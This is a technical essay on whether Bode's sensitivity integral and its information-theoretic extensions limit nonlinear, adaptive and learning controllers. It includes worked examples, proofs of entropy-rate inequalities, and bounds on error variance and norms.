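# Whether control-theoretic fundamental limits extend to nonlinear and learning agents

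## Bode's integral and the kinds of limit it is compared with

Control theory studies how to steer a system by measuring its behaviour and acting on the measurement, as a thermostat does with a room. Most of the theory concerns how to design such feedback, but a smaller part concerns what no design can achieve. That part goes back to Hendrik Bode, an engineer who worked on feedback amplifiers in the 1940s. Bode's sensitivity integral shows that a linear feedback loop which suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. Control engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it somewhere else.

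The theorem applies to linear systems whose equations don't change over time. Real machines meet that condition only approximately, and a controller that learned its behaviour from data may not meet it at all. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that improves its actions by trial and error, forms a feedback loop with its surroundings, as does a language model that runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. Whether anything like Bode's limit applies to them depends on what the integral fixes and which assumptions the proof needs.

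### The loop and its sensitivity function

The plant is the system under control, and the controller is the device that acts on it. Time runs in steps k = 0, 1, 2, … A disturbance d(k), such as a gust of wind, adds to the plant's output, and the controller has to hold the result near a target, here zero. The controller receives the remaining error e(k) and computes an action. The plant's response to that action subtracts y(k) from the disturbance, so e(k) = d(k) − y(k).

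Suppose the loop is linear (the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each) and time-invariant (the same rule applies at every step). Controller and plant in series then form the open loop L, which turns e into y. Engineers write L as a transfer function, a ratio of polynomials in a complex variable z, where 1/z stands for a delay of one step. Putting y = Le into the equation for the error gives e = Sd, with

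S = 1 / (1 + L).

Here S is the sensitivity function, and its magnitude |S| at a frequency ω is the factor by which the loop multiplies a disturbance of that frequency. A constant disturbance has ω = 0, and one that changes sign at every step has ω = π. Feedback helps at frequencies where |S| is below 1 and is worse than no control where |S| is above 1.

A causal controller acts only on what it has received so far. Any controller that reacts to live measurements is causal, but in robotics and batch processing the desired path is often known in advance. Schuster (2025), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, notes that a non-causal controller can then achieve perfect control even of a plant with a time delay. A strictly proper loop has a delay of at least one step, so y(k) depends on errors only up to e(k − 1). A pole of L is a value p of z at which L becomes infinite. It corresponds to a component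 of the open loop's motion that is multiplied by p at each step. If |p| > 1, the pole is unstable, and the component grows without bound unless feedback holds it back.

For a strictly proper L and a stable closed loop, Bode's integral in discrete time reads

(1/2π) ∫ log₂ |S(e^{jω})| dω = Σ log₂ |pᵢ|,

where the integral runs from −π to π and the sum covers the unstable poles of the open loop. The left side is the average of log₂ |S| over frequency, in bits. Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997), in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, prove it in this form, and Mohtadi, in *Bode's integral theorem for discrete-time systems*, gave an early journal derivation. If the open loop is stable, the sum is empty and the average is zero. The choice of controller enters the right side in one way only: a controller that is itself unstable adds its own poles to the sum and so makes the total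 larger.

### Two loops worked through

If S(z) = 1 − 0.5/z, then e(k) = d(k) − 0.5 d(k−1), so the loop subtracts half of the previous step's disturbance. The open loop is L(z) = 0.5/(z − 0.5), which has a single, stable pole at 0.5. The loop halves a constant disturbance but multiplies one that flips sign at every step by 1.5, because the correction arrives a step late and so has the wrong sign. The gain passes through 1 at ω ≈ 1.32, so the loop attenuates disturbances over the lower 42 per cent of the band and amplifies them over the other 58 per cent. In bits, the gain rises from −1 at the lowest frequency to +0.58 at the highest, and its average over the band is exactly zero.

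The loop L(z) = 2/(z − 2) gives S(z) = 1 − 2/z. Its open-loop pole at 2 makes the output double at every step without feedback. With feedback, the gain |S| is 1 at the lowest frequency and 3 at the highest, and the average of log₂|S| over frequency is log₂ 2, or one bit. A different controller changes the gains but not this average. For example, feedback stabilizes L(z) = K/(z − 2) for any K between 1 and 3. With K = 1.5, the gain is 2 at every frequency. With K = 2.5, the loop reduces constant disturbances to two thirds of their size but multiplies the fastest ones by 6.

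*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) makes the same comparison on loops from engineering textbooks. For a magnetic-levitation system with an unstable pole at 1.2214, direct integration and the formula both give an average of about 0.29 bits.

The average by itself puts no ceiling on |S| at any one frequency, but a designer who insists on good suppression over a given band can work out the least possible peak elsewhere. If |S| stays below α for all frequencies up to θ, Seron and colleagues show that the peak of |S| is at least

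(1/α)^{θ/(π−θ)} × (Π |pᵢ|)^{π/(π−θ)}.

Tenfold suppression over the lower half of the band therefore forces a peak of at least 10 if the open loop is stable, and at least 40 if it has a pole at 2. If the open loop is stable and the suppression covers only the lower quarter, the peak must be at least about 2.2.

Stein (2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture, argues that both the suppression and the amplification have to fit below the available bandwidth, the frequency up to which hardware matches its model. Without this limit, a designer working in continuous time, where the frequency axis has no upper end, could in principle spread the amplification so thinly over high frequencies that it hardly mattered. Stein uses the limit to explain why people can balance a long stick on a hand but not a very short one. A shorter stick falls faster, so its unstable pole is larger, while the bandwidth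 of the human arm and eye stays the same.

### What the proof assumes

Emami-Naeini and de Roover give an elementary proof that shows where each assumption is used. In a linear, time-invariant loop, S is a ratio of two polynomials, with the open-loop poles as the roots of the numerator and the closed-loop poles as the roots of the denominator. The logarithm turns this ratio into a sum with one term per root, and the average of log₂ |e^{jω} − p| over all frequencies is zero if |p| ≤ 1 and log₂ |p| otherwise. In a stable loop, every closed-loop pole lies inside the unit circle, so those terms average to zero and only the unstable open-loop poles contribute. Their theorem covers all proper loops, including those that respond instantly, but the proof needs the one-step delay. With L = 1, for example, |S| is one half at every frequency and the average is −1 bit instead of zero.

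Textbooks more often use complex analysis. Frazzoli's *Lecture 16* (2011) treats the continuous-time case with Cauchy's integral theorem, assuming that S has no poles or zeros in the unstable region. Then log S is analytic there, meaning differentiable with no singular points, so its values on the boundary determine its values inside. An unstable open-loop pole violates this assumption because it is a zero of S. Dividing out such zeros first restores the assumption, and the factors removed supply the right side of the formula.

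These limits all depend on a function S(z), which a nonlinear loop does not have. A linear, time-invariant system responds to a sine wave with a sine wave of the same frequency, so one complex number per frequency describes it completely. A device that cubes its input turns cos ωk into a mixture of cos ωk and cos 3ωk, and doubling the input makes the output eight times as large. A nonlinear loop therefore has no single gain at each frequency to average, and no polynomial whose roots could serve as poles. Seron and colleagues instead define sensitivity for nonlinear loops as an operator that maps whole disturbance signals to whole error signals. They also point out that superposition no longer holds, so a nonlinear estimator whose error stays bounded under each of two noise sources alone is not guaranteed to keep it bounded when both act at once.

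### Entropy, entropy rate and mutual information

The other way to do without transfer functions is to describe the signals and leave the system between them largely unspecified. *Bode Integral Limitation For Irrational Systems* (2022)

 recounts how several researchers took this route and tied the integral to the entropy rate of the loop's output. One early result in the history that *Bode Integral Limitation For Irrational Systems* gives is that linear, stationary feedback around a stable open loop cannot reduce a related entropy at all. The quantities come from information theory, and Okano, Hara and Ishii, in *Characterization of a complementary sensitivity property in feedback control*, set out their definitions for feedback loops.

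Differential entropy measures how uncertain a continuous-valued quantity x is. If x has probability density p, its differential entropy is h(x) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx. If x is uniformly distributed over an interval of width w, then h(x) = log₂ w, which is 3 bits for a width of 8 and −2 bits for a width of 1/4. Negative values are therefore normal, and only differences between entropies have a direct meaning. A Gaussian quantity with variance 1 has an entropy of about 2.0 bits, and doubling its standard deviation adds exactly 1 bit.

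The entropy rate of a signal is the limit, as k grows, of the joint entropy of its first k values divided by k. For a signal without memory, it equals the entropy of a single value, and memory lowers it. Suppose each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a new, independent Gaussian term of variance 1. On its own, a value has a variance of about 5.3 and an entropy of about 3.2 bits. An observer who knows the past values is uncertain only about the new term, called the innovation, so the entropy rate is about 2.0 bits per step. If a signal's past completely determines its next value, the entropy rate is minus infinity.

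For stationary Gaussian signals, the entropy rate is the average over frequency of ½ log₂(2πe Φ), where Φ is the power spectrum, the signal's power at each frequency. A linear loop multiplies the spectrum of the disturbance d by |S|² to give the spectrum of the error e, so the average of log₂ |S| is the entropy rate of e minus the entropy rate of d. In the loop with the pole at 2, a memoryless Gaussian disturbance of variance 1 has an entropy rate of 2.0 bits per step, and the error has an entropy rate of 3.0. Without the Gaussian assumption, the spectral formula gives only an upper bound on the entropy rate. But the difference of entropy rates can still be defined where S is not, and the entropy-rate proof uses this.

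Mutual information I(x; y) is the entropy of x minus the entropy that remains once y is known, measured in bits. Suppose y is the sum of a Gaussian x with variance 3 and independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Observing y halves the standard deviation of x, from 1.73 to 0.87, so the mutual information is one bit. The mutual information rate is the mutual information per time step. If a new x arrives at every step, the rate is one bit per step. If x stays the same and only the noise is new, each further measurement adds less information than the one before, and the rate is zero.

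### Four kinds of limit

Writers compare Bode's integral with limits from statistics, communication and machine learning, but these limits do not all have the same logical form. Bode's result is an identity that holds for every linear, time-invariant controller that stabilizes the loop. Only an identity of this kind justifies concluding that every gain has a matching loss. Stein describes Bode's result as a conservation law and proposes calling the conserved quantity "dirt", which a designer can shovel from one frequency to another but never remove.

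A lower bound is a weaker limit than an equality. Seron and colleagues open their book with the Cramér–Rao inequality from statistics, which sets a minimum variance for any unbiased estimator of an unknown parameter. Some estimators reach this minimum, but many do not, and those can be improved without getting worse at anything else. Information-theoretic versions of Bode's integral are often lower bounds too. Okano and colleagues study the complementary sensitivity T = 1 − S, which governs how measurement noise reaches the output. Complex analysis gives an equality for the average of log |T|, while their entropy argument gives only a lower bound. Similarly, *Sensitivity Analysis of Continuous-Time Linear Control Systems* (2018) bounds a sensitivity integral from below by a difference of two mutual information rates, for stationary loops with Gaussian noise. A loop above such a bound may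 be able to improve at some frequencies without getting worse at others, so the bound alone does not imply the waterbed effect.

Engineers also use "limit" to mean a trade-off curve, which shows the best attainable combinations of two goals for one class of designs on given equipment. For the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, Stein assumed a simple shape for |S| and derived the peak it must have. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) restates this peak as exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ], where p is the unstable pole, Ω₁ the band of good performance and Ωₐ the available bandwidth. With p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40 radians per second, the peak is 1.73, well above the 1.31 that would guarantee the phase margin (the tolerance for extra lag) in the military specification. But Grauer questions the figure of 40. Stein attributed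 it mainly to the bending of the airframe, and NASA documents put the first bending frequencies at about 70 radians per second. Using 70 for Ωₐ lowers the peak to 1.37. The new bandwidth estimate shifts the trade-off curve but leaves Bode's integral unchanged.

Finally, some limits are averages over all problems. For example, any rule for guessing the next digit of a binary sequence is right half the time when averaged over all sequences of a given length, with equal weight on each. The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory have this form. Control engineers also use the phrase "no free lunch", and Emami-Naeini and de Roover apply it to Bode's integral, but only as a figure of speech. Bode's average is over the frequencies of a single loop, so it constrains even an engineer who only ever builds that loop. An average over all problems does not determine how well a rule does on any particular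 one, and a rule used only on sequences with a regular pattern can be right nearly every time.

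## An entropy-rate limit for every causal controller

Because the average of log₂ |S| is a difference of entropy rates when the signals are stationary and Gaussian, one can write Bode's integral without S:

h(e) − h(d) = Σ log₂ |pᵢ|.

The loop e(k) = d(k) − 0.5 d(k−1) is an example with a stable open loop. If d is Gaussian and memoryless with variance 1, the error has variance 1.25, so a single error is more uncertain than a single disturbance. But successive errors are correlated, and knowing the past errors reduces the uncertainty of the next one to 2.0 bits per step, the same as for the disturbance. The difference between the two entropy rates is therefore zero, as the equation requires.

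*A Nonlinear Version of Bode's Sensitivity Integral* (Iglesias and Zang, 2002) extends this form to nonlinear loops. A causal controller with no advance information cannot make the entropy rate of the error smaller than that of the disturbance.

### The proof

Let w stand for everything random in the loop other than the disturbance: the initial state of the plant, noise in the sensors and any random numbers that the controller draws. Let Eₖ be the list of errors before step k, from e(0) to e(k−1), and Dₖ the matching list of disturbances. The loop has a delay of at least one step, so

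e(k) = d(k) − y(k), with y(k) = gₖ(Eₖ, w).

The function gₖ describes the controller and plant together, and it can have any form and change from one step to the next. A vertical bar means "given", so h(x | w) is the entropy that remains in x once w is known.

1. The entropy of a list is the sum of the entropies of its entries, each given the earlier ones. So h(Eₙ | w) = Σ h(e(k) | Eₖ, w), with k running from 0 to n − 1.
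2. Given Eₖ and w, y(k) is a fixed number. Subtracting a fixed number moves a probability density without changing its shape, so h(e(k) | Eₖ, w) = h(d(k) | Eₖ, w).
3. Given w, the past errors and the past disturbances determine each other, because d(j) = e(j) + y(j) at every earlier step. So h(d(k) | Eₖ, w) = h(d(k) | Dₖ, w).
4. The disturbance is independent of w, so knowing w does not help to predict it, and h(d(k) | Dₖ, w) = h(d(k) | Dₖ).
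5. Adding up the steps gives h(Eₙ | w) = h(Dₙ).

By the definition of mutual information, h(Eₙ) exceeds h(Eₙ | w) by I(Eₙ; w). Therefore

h(Eₙ) = h(Dₙ) + I(Eₙ; w).

Mutual information is never negative, so h(Eₙ) ≥ h(Dₙ) for every n. Dividing by n and letting n go to infinity gives h(e) ≥ h(d) for the entropy rates.

Iglesias and Zang use a geometric form of the argument. For fixed w, the disturbances are functions of the errors: d(0) = e(0) + g₀, d(1) = e(1) + g₁(e(0)), d(2) = e(2) + g₂(e(0), e(1)), and so on. The Jacobian of this map is the matrix of its partial derivatives, and for three steps its rows are (1, 0, 0), (a, 1, 0) and (b, c, 1). The entries above the diagonal are zero because of causality, and the diagonal entries are one because each disturbance adds directly to its own error. A triangular matrix with ones on the diagonal has determinant 1 whatever a, b and c are, so the map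 preserves volume. Differential entropy depends on how much volume a signal's density fills, so it is the same for the errors as for the disturbances.

Consider two time steps, with d(0) and d(1) independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the pair is spread evenly over a square of area 1. A controller that cubes the previous error gives e(0) = d(0) and e(1) = d(1) − d(0)³. This slides each vertical slice of the square down by d(0)³, which bends the square but leaves its area at 1. If the controller instead uses a table with one entry for errors below 0.5 and another for errors above, it cuts the square in two and slides the halves by different amounts. The area is still 1, even though the derivative doesn't exist at the cut, because the five steps above don't use a derivative.

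### Where the assumptions enter

Without the delay, y(k) would depend on e(k), so it would not be a fixed number in step 2. This is why the limit does not apply to the instantly responding loop with L = 1.

Step 2 also requires the disturbance to add to the output. Turning a ship's bow into the waves changes how strongly they act on it, so a rough model would be e(k) = g(past) × d(k). The entropy then changes by the average of log₂ |g|, which the helmsman can make negative. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Networked Control Systems via an Information Theoretic Approach*, Okano, Ishii and Hara (2008) find a term of this kind for measurement noise that passes through a nonlinear function inside the controller. The entropy of the signal reaching the plant shifts by the average logarithm of that function's slope.

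The equality in step 4 requires w to be independent of the disturbance. If the controller has a forecast of the disturbance, w contains information that helps to predict d(k), and the equality fails. *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information* (Martins, Dahleh and Doyle, 2007) accounts for such a forecast by subtracting the rate at which it carries information about the disturbance.

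Finally, the disturbance needs a probability density with finite differential entropy. A disturbance set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss has no density, and its differential entropy is minus infinity. No controller can predict the toss, but the inequality rules out nothing in this case, so any limit has to come from another argument.

The proof does not assume linearity, time invariance, stationarity, stability or Gaussian signals. *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control* (Fang and Zhu, 2019) proves a closely related result for the entropy of the error at a single step, assuming only that the loop is strictly causal and that the disturbance is independent of the initial state.

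The formula for h(Eₙ) is an equality, but its last term depends on the controller. Okano and colleagues split that term into information about the plant's initial state and information about a second noise source, and they call the result a conservation law. It is strictly a conservation law only if w is known exactly, since the information term is then zero and h(Eₙ) = h(Dₙ) for every controller. Otherwise the total depends on the controller. In their simulations of a plant with an unstable pole near 1.05, the lower bound on the average log gain from input noise to the plant's input signal was 0.07 bits. One controller gave 1.38 bits and a more aggressive one gave 6.23 bits. Both exceeded the bound because they also fed measurement noise into the plant.

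### Lookup tables, adaptive controllers and neural networks

The proof assumes only that the controller is a function of past data. A lookup table is a function with jumps, and a neural network with fixed weights is a complicated function that doesn't change between steps. An adaptive controller changes its gains as it runs, but it computes them from past errors, so the update rule is part of gₖ. The same is true of a network that keeps training while it controls the plant. If the network explores at random, its random draws are part of w and can only add to the entropy of the error.

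Fang and Zhu apply this argument to any machine learning algorithm used as a controller, because any such algorithm maps past inputs to outputs. They also allow randomized controllers, but their written proof conditions only on the initial state. For a randomized controller, the proof must also condition on the random draws, which w includes. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) likewise includes controllers based on reinforcement learning and deep learning among those the information-theoretic limits cover.

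Training can't get around the limit, because h(d) depends on the true distribution of the disturbance. The limit holds even for a controller that knows this distribution perfectly, and a network that has to estimate it from data can at best match that controller. An exception is when the training data contain the very disturbance that the network will later face, such as a recording of a machine cycle that repeats exactly. The weights then depend on the disturbance, and step 4 fails for the same reason as with a forecast.

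### How the result developed

The entropy argument began with chaotic disturbances, which follow a fixed rule but cannot be predicted far ahead because small differences in their starting point grow quickly. Jonckheere and Wu (1992), in *Chaotic Disturbance Rejection and Bode Limitation*, measured chaos by its Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, the rate at which measurements of limited precision continue to supply new information. They found that linear, stationary feedback around a stable open loop cannot reduce this entropy. For random disturbances, they concluded that Bode's limit in general prevents a decrease in the Shannon entropy rate. A follow-up, Jonckheere, Hammad and Wu's *Chaotic disturbance rejection a Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy approach* (1993), gives the chaotic result for closed loops that are stable, minimum phase and measure-preserving (their motion leaves probabilities unchanged).

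Martins and colleagues warn that the two kinds of entropy may not be compatible. Consider a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step and drops its integer part. Its Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is one bit per step, because each step reveals one more binary digit. But its exact present value determines the next one, so its differential entropy rate is minus infinity. For this disturbance, h(e) ≥ h(d) therefore sets no limit, while Jonckheere and Wu's version still does.

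Iglesias first extended the entropy argument to linear systems that vary over time and then, in 2001, to nonlinear minimum-phase systems. His 2002 paper with Zang builds on that work. It assumes that the open loop is globally exponentially stable, so that it returns to rest at a geometric rate from any starting point, and it assumes fading memory, meaning that the effect of past inputs fades over time. Under these conditions the entropy-rate difference is exactly zero, as in Bode's original theorem for stable open loops. The paper concludes that Bode's result is "not a consequence of the linearity of feedback, but of causality".

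Equality needs these additional conditions because without them the errors may keep providing information about the loop's initial state. In a stable loop, the initial state's influence dies out. For example, in the loop e(k) = d(k) − 0.5 d(k−1), the errors carry at most 0.21 bits in total about the initial state, however long the loop runs, so the information rate is zero. Iglesias and Zang's proof is different. They replace the loop with a polynomial that depends on a finite number of past steps, apply the Jacobian argument to it, and repeat the argument for the inverse system to get the opposite inequality. They show that the polynomial's output can be made arbitrarily close to the loop's, but they do not bound the remaining difference's effect on the entropy. That step needs more argument because a very small change in a signal can shift its entropy rate by a fixed amount.

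For unstable open loops, Iglesias and Zang tried a factorization that is routine in linear theory. It splits S into an inner factor, which preserves the total energy of every signal, and an outer factor, which has a stable inverse. In the linear case, the inner factor leaves the entropy rate unchanged, and the outer factor accounts for the whole increase. For nonlinear loops, they derived a formula for the outer factor's contribution and showed that it is positive in a special case. But the formula relies on a conjecture that the outer factor has fading memory, and they conjectured, but did not prove, that the inner factor contributes nothing. This left unstable nonlinear loops without a complete formula, and later work approached them by other means. Zang and Iglesias (2003) published this line of work in a journal as *Nonlinear extension of Bode's integral based on an information-theoretic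 interpretation*.

Martins and colleagues studied linear plants with arbitrary causal controllers, including controllers that handle only discrete symbols. They note, however, that the proof of their entropy inequality does not depend on the plant being linear. The inequality holds for any nonlinear loop with a delay of at least one step. They need a linear plant only later, when they express the information about the initial state in terms of unstable poles.

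### A correction to Shannon's formula

The equation between entropy rates and log |S| resembles a much older formula. In the 1948 paper that founded information theory, Claude Shannon stated that a linear filter raises the entropy rate of a signal by the average over frequency of the logarithm of its gain. Derpich, Müller and Østergaard (2021), in *The Entropy Gain of Linear Systems and Some of Its Implications*, show that this is false for a large class of filters. (They also find a stray factor of two in Shannon's version.)

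Their example is a filter that adds twice the previous input to the present one. Its average log gain is one bit, so Shannon's formula predicts that entropy increases by one bit per step. But if the filter starts from rest, the matrix that maps its inputs to its outputs is triangular with ones on the diagonal, so the entropy doesn't change. Over three steps, the filter stretches signals by factors of 2.71 and 1.90 in two directions and shrinks them by a factor of 0.19 in a third. The product of these factors is 1, so a cube of possible inputs becomes a long, thin box of the same volume.

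Shannon's argument treated the filter as scaling each frequency separately. This is exact only for a filter whose input wraps around, with the end of the signal feeding into its beginning. A causal filter behaves almost identically over long stretches, except that each zero outside the unit circle gives it one direction in which it shrinks signals exponentially. This shrinkage cancels the expansion in all the other directions. A little independent noise at the output undoes the cancellation, because it adds spread in the directions where the filter leaves almost none. For a broad class of inputs, including independent Gaussian and uniform ones, Derpich and colleagues prove that the full entropy gain appears if the output noise lasts at least as many steps as there are zeros outside the circle, or if the initial state is random, however small the variance.

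In a feedback loop, the unstable open-loop poles are the zeros of S, so the correction applies directly. With L(z) = 2/(z − 2), the loop gives e(0) = d(0) − y(0) at the start and e(k) = d(k) − 2d(k−1) afterwards. If y(0) is exactly zero, the errors have the same entropy as the disturbances for every n, although the average of log₂ |S| is one bit. Now let y(0) be Gaussian with a small variance τ², and let the disturbance be memoryless and Gaussian with variance 1. The entropy of the first n errors then exceeds that of the disturbances by

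½ log₂(1 + τ²(4ⁿ − 1)/3) bits.

For τ = 0.001, the excess is 0.2 bits after ten steps, 89 after a hundred and 989 after a thousand, so the rate approaches one bit per step. These extra bits come from the starting point, y(0). In the sum e(0) + e(1)/2 + e(2)/4 + …, every disturbance except the last cancels, leaving −y(0) plus a remainder that halves at each step, so the errors determine y(0) with one more bit of precision per step. The error has the full 3.0 bits per step in a loop that has always been running in a stationary state, where y(0) is random, and 2.0 bits per step when the starting point is known exactly.

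The inequality h(e) ≥ h(d) still holds after the correction, because the triangular proof never uses Shannon's formula. But a proof that converts the average of log |S| into an entropy difference must specify the source of the randomness. Martins and colleagues assume that the plant's initial state has finite entropy. Okano and colleagues make the same assumption about the plant but fix the controller's initial state. A fixed initial state carries no information, so their bound omits the controller's own unstable poles, which count in Bode's integral. For the more aggressive of their two controllers, the linear formula guarantees 0.59 bits, while the entropy bound guarantees only 0.07.

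### From entropy back to frequency

Engineers usually want to know the power at each frequency, but for a nonlinear loop the entropy limit gives only part of this information. Martins and colleagues replace |S| with the square root of Φₑ/Φ_d, the ratio of the error's power spectrum to the disturbance's. This quantity equals |S| in a linear loop without preview, but it generally depends on the disturbance when the controller is nonlinear.

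Fang (2014), in *Three laws of feedback systems*, derives an equation for the average of its logarithm. Let J be the amount by which the spectral formula, the average of ½ log₂(2πe Φ), exceeds a signal's true entropy rate. J is never negative. Then

average of log₂ √(Φₑ/Φ_d) = J(e) − J(d) + an information rate.

The information rate measures how much the loop's corrections reveal about the error beyond what past errors already show. It is zero if the loop contains no hidden randomness. Fang describes J as a measure of how far a signal is from Gaussian and states that it is zero only for Gaussian signals. That is right for signals that are stationary from the start, but his theorem also covers signals that only approach stationarity over time. For example, if the loop with a pole at 2 starts from y(0) = 0 under a Gaussian disturbance, its errors are Gaussian at every step, but J is one bit.

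If the disturbance is stationary and Gaussian, J(d) = 0 and the average cannot be negative. Any causal controller, linear or not, that reduces the error spectrum at some frequencies relative to no control must therefore raise it at others. Okano and colleagues state the spectral formula for all weakly stationary signals (those whose mean and correlations don't change over time), but their bounds on spectra require Gaussian noise.

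With other disturbances, a nonlinear controller can do better at every frequency at once. Let a(k) be memoryless Gaussian noise of variance 1, starting at step 0, and let d(k) = a(k) + a(k−1)a(k−2). The values of d are uncorrelated and, after the first two steps, have variance 2, so the spectrum is flat and no linear, time-invariant loop can lower the total power. A controller that multiplies the last two errors, y(k) = e(k−1)e(k−2), removes the product exactly and leaves e(k) = a(k). This halves the power at every frequency, for an average of −0.5 bits, which equals −J(d). The disturbance d and the error e have the same entropy rate, 2.0 bits per step.

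## What an entropy limit says about the size of errors

In the last example, the controller halved the power of the error while the entropy rate stayed at 2.0 bits per step. A controller can also make the error much larger without changing its entropy rate. Suppose the disturbance is memoryless Gaussian noise of variance 1, and a badly tuned controller subtracts 100 after every positive error and adds 100 after every negative one. The errors jump between about −100 and +100, and their mean square is about 10,000. But anyone who has seen the last error knows the sign of the next one and is uncertain only about the noise. The entropy rate is therefore still 2.0 bits per step, the same as with no control.

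Entropy rate measures how unpredictable the errors are, but engineers usually care about how large they are. Martins and colleagues use entropy rate to measure performance partly because it is technically convenient, and they list inequalities that relate it to variance and to the power spectrum. These inequalities imply that errors with a high entropy rate must be large, but they don't guarantee that errors with a low entropy rate are small.

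### From entropy to variance

Let σ² be the variance of the error in a stationary loop. Among all probability densities with variance σ², the Gaussian has the largest entropy, ½ log₂(2πeσ²), so a single error has at most this much. Memory can only lower the entropy rate below the entropy of a single error. Combining the two steps and solving for σ² gives

σ² ≥ 2^{2h(e)} / (2πe).

The e in the denominator is Euler's number (about 2.718), so 2πe is about 17.08. The first inequality is an equality only for Gaussian errors, and the second only for errors that are independent from one time step to the next, so the variance equals the bound only if the errors are white Gaussian noise. A causal controller without advance information has h(e) ≥ h(d), so replacing h(e) with h(d) on the right gives a lower bound on the error variance that depends only on the disturbance.

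Memoryless Gaussian noise of variance 1 has an entropy of 2.05 bits and a floor of 1. A memoryless uniform disturbance with the same variance has a width of √12, or about 3.46, and an entropy of 1.79 bits. This difference of about 0.25 bits lowers the floor to 12/17.08, or about 0.70.

The minimum error variance is 1. The disturbance d(k) is independent of everything the controller has received, so it is also independent of the correction y(k). The variance of the error is then 1 plus the variance of the correction, and the best policy is to do nothing. The bound is only 0.70 because the proof uses a comparison between a uniform density and a Gaussian one, so the gap does not mean that a controller could remove 30 per cent of the variance.

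Fang writes the floor as the disturbance's variance multiplied by γ² × 2^{−2J(d)}. γ² is the spectral flatness, the geometric mean of the power spectrum divided by its ordinary mean. It is 1 for a flat spectrum and smaller for any other. J(d) is the amount by which the disturbance's entropy rate falls below the value given by the spectral formula. For the uniform disturbance, γ² is 1 and 2^{−2J(d)} is 0.70. For the Gaussian signal in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a new term of variance 1, γ² is 0.19 and 2^{−2J(d)} is 1. That signal has a variance of 5.3, so the floor is 1, and a controller reaches it by subtracting 0.9 times the last disturbance.

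The uniform example shows that some memoryless disturbances with fractions below 1 are as impossible to reduce as white Gaussian noise, which Fang suggests is the worst disturbance because its fraction is 1 and no controller can reduce its variance. In *Fundamental Limitations of Feedback and Networked Feedback Systems*, Fang, Chen and Ishii apply the same bound to state estimators, which run a model of a system and correct it with each new measurement. The variance of the mismatch between measured and predicted output is at least the corresponding fraction of the output's variance.

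### Floors on average and worst-case errors

Variance is only one measure of size. Fang and Zhu derive a floor for a whole family of measures, the L_p norms (E|e(k)|^p)^{1/p}, where E denotes the average over all random outcomes and p is at least 1. With p = 1 this is the average absolute error, with p = 2 the root-mean-square error, and as p goes to infinity it approaches the largest error that can occur. Their bound is

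(E|e(k)|^p)^{1/p} ≥ 2^{h(d(k) | Dₖ)} / c_p, with c_p = 2Γ((p+1)/p)(pe)^{1/p}.

Here Dₖ is the list of past disturbances, Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the e in c_p is again 2.718. c_p is about 5.44 for p = 1 and 4.13 for p = 2, and it approaches 2 as p goes to infinity.

The proof has the same two parts as that of the variance bound. First, causality implies that the entropy of e(k) is at least h, the entropy of d(k) given the past disturbances. Second, an error with a given L_p norm can only have so much entropy. For example, in the worst case (p = ∞), an error that always lies between −M and M has an entropy of at most log₂ 2M, so M is at least 2^h/2. The bound holds at each step, so neither the disturbance nor the error has to be stationary.

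The following table compares the floors with the best that any causal controller can achieve against three memoryless disturbances of variance 1. It assumes a stable plant, which the controller can leave alone. All three densities are symmetric about zero, so any correction can only increase these measures, and the controller again does best by doing nothing.

| Disturbance | Average absolute error: floor / best | Root-mean-square error: floor / best | Largest error: floor / best |
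|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.76 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 2.07 / unbounded |
| Uniform | 0.64 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 1.00 | 1.73 / 1.73 |
| Double exponential | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 1.92 / unbounded |

Fang and Zhu show that the floor is tight under two conditions. The error must have a density proportional to exp(−|x|^p/(pμ^p)), where μ sets its width, and it must carry no information about past disturbances or the initial state. This density is double exponential for p = 1, Gaussian for p = 2 and uniform in the limit of large p. Given the past, a controller can shift the density of the disturbance d(k) but not change its shape. A controller can therefore reach the floor only if d(k), given any past, already has the required shape, always with the same width.

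This weakens two pieces of design advice. Fang and Zhu recommend making the error as close to uniform as possible to keep its maximum small. This can't work against memoryless Gaussian noise, because every causal controller leaves the error unbounded. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* concludes that the best controller for a Gaussian disturbance must be nonlinear unless p = 2, since a linear one leaves the error Gaussian and so above the floor. That would follow only if some controller reached the floor. For memoryless Gaussian noise of variance 1 and p = 4, the floor is 1.26, but no controller, linear or nonlinear, does better than the 1.32 that results from doing nothing.

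For p = 2, a stable plant and a stationary Gaussian disturbance, the same paper shows that the floor equals the value given by the Kolmogorov–Szegő formula, a classical result for the smallest mean-square error in predicting a signal one step ahead, so using entropy does not weaken the bound in this case.

### The sensitivity-like function

Martins and colleagues replace |S| with √(Φₑ/Φ_d), which they call a sensitivity-like function. *Sensitivity Analysis of Continuous-Time Systems based on Power Spectral Density* (2018) shows that in continuous time the integral of this function agrees with that of the classical sensitivity function if the disturbance is stationary in its mean and correlations.

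In a nonlinear loop, the function depends on the disturbance. An example is the loop e(k) = d(k) − 0.5 d(k−1) with the actuator, the part that carries out the correction, limited to ±1. If the disturbance is memoryless Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the actuator practically never reaches its limit, and the function rises from 0.5 at the lowest frequency to 1.5 at the highest, as in the linear loop. With a standard deviation of 100, the corrections are tiny compared with the disturbance, and the function stays between 0.99 and 1.01.

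Even the disturbance's spectrum doesn't determine the function. With the controller that multiplies the last two errors, the function is 0.71 at every frequency when the disturbance is a(k) + a(k−1)a(k−2). Memoryless Gaussian noise of variance 2 has the same flat spectrum, but with this controller a run of large errors eventually produces still larger products, and the errors grow without bound. The error then has no spectrum, so the function doesn't exist.

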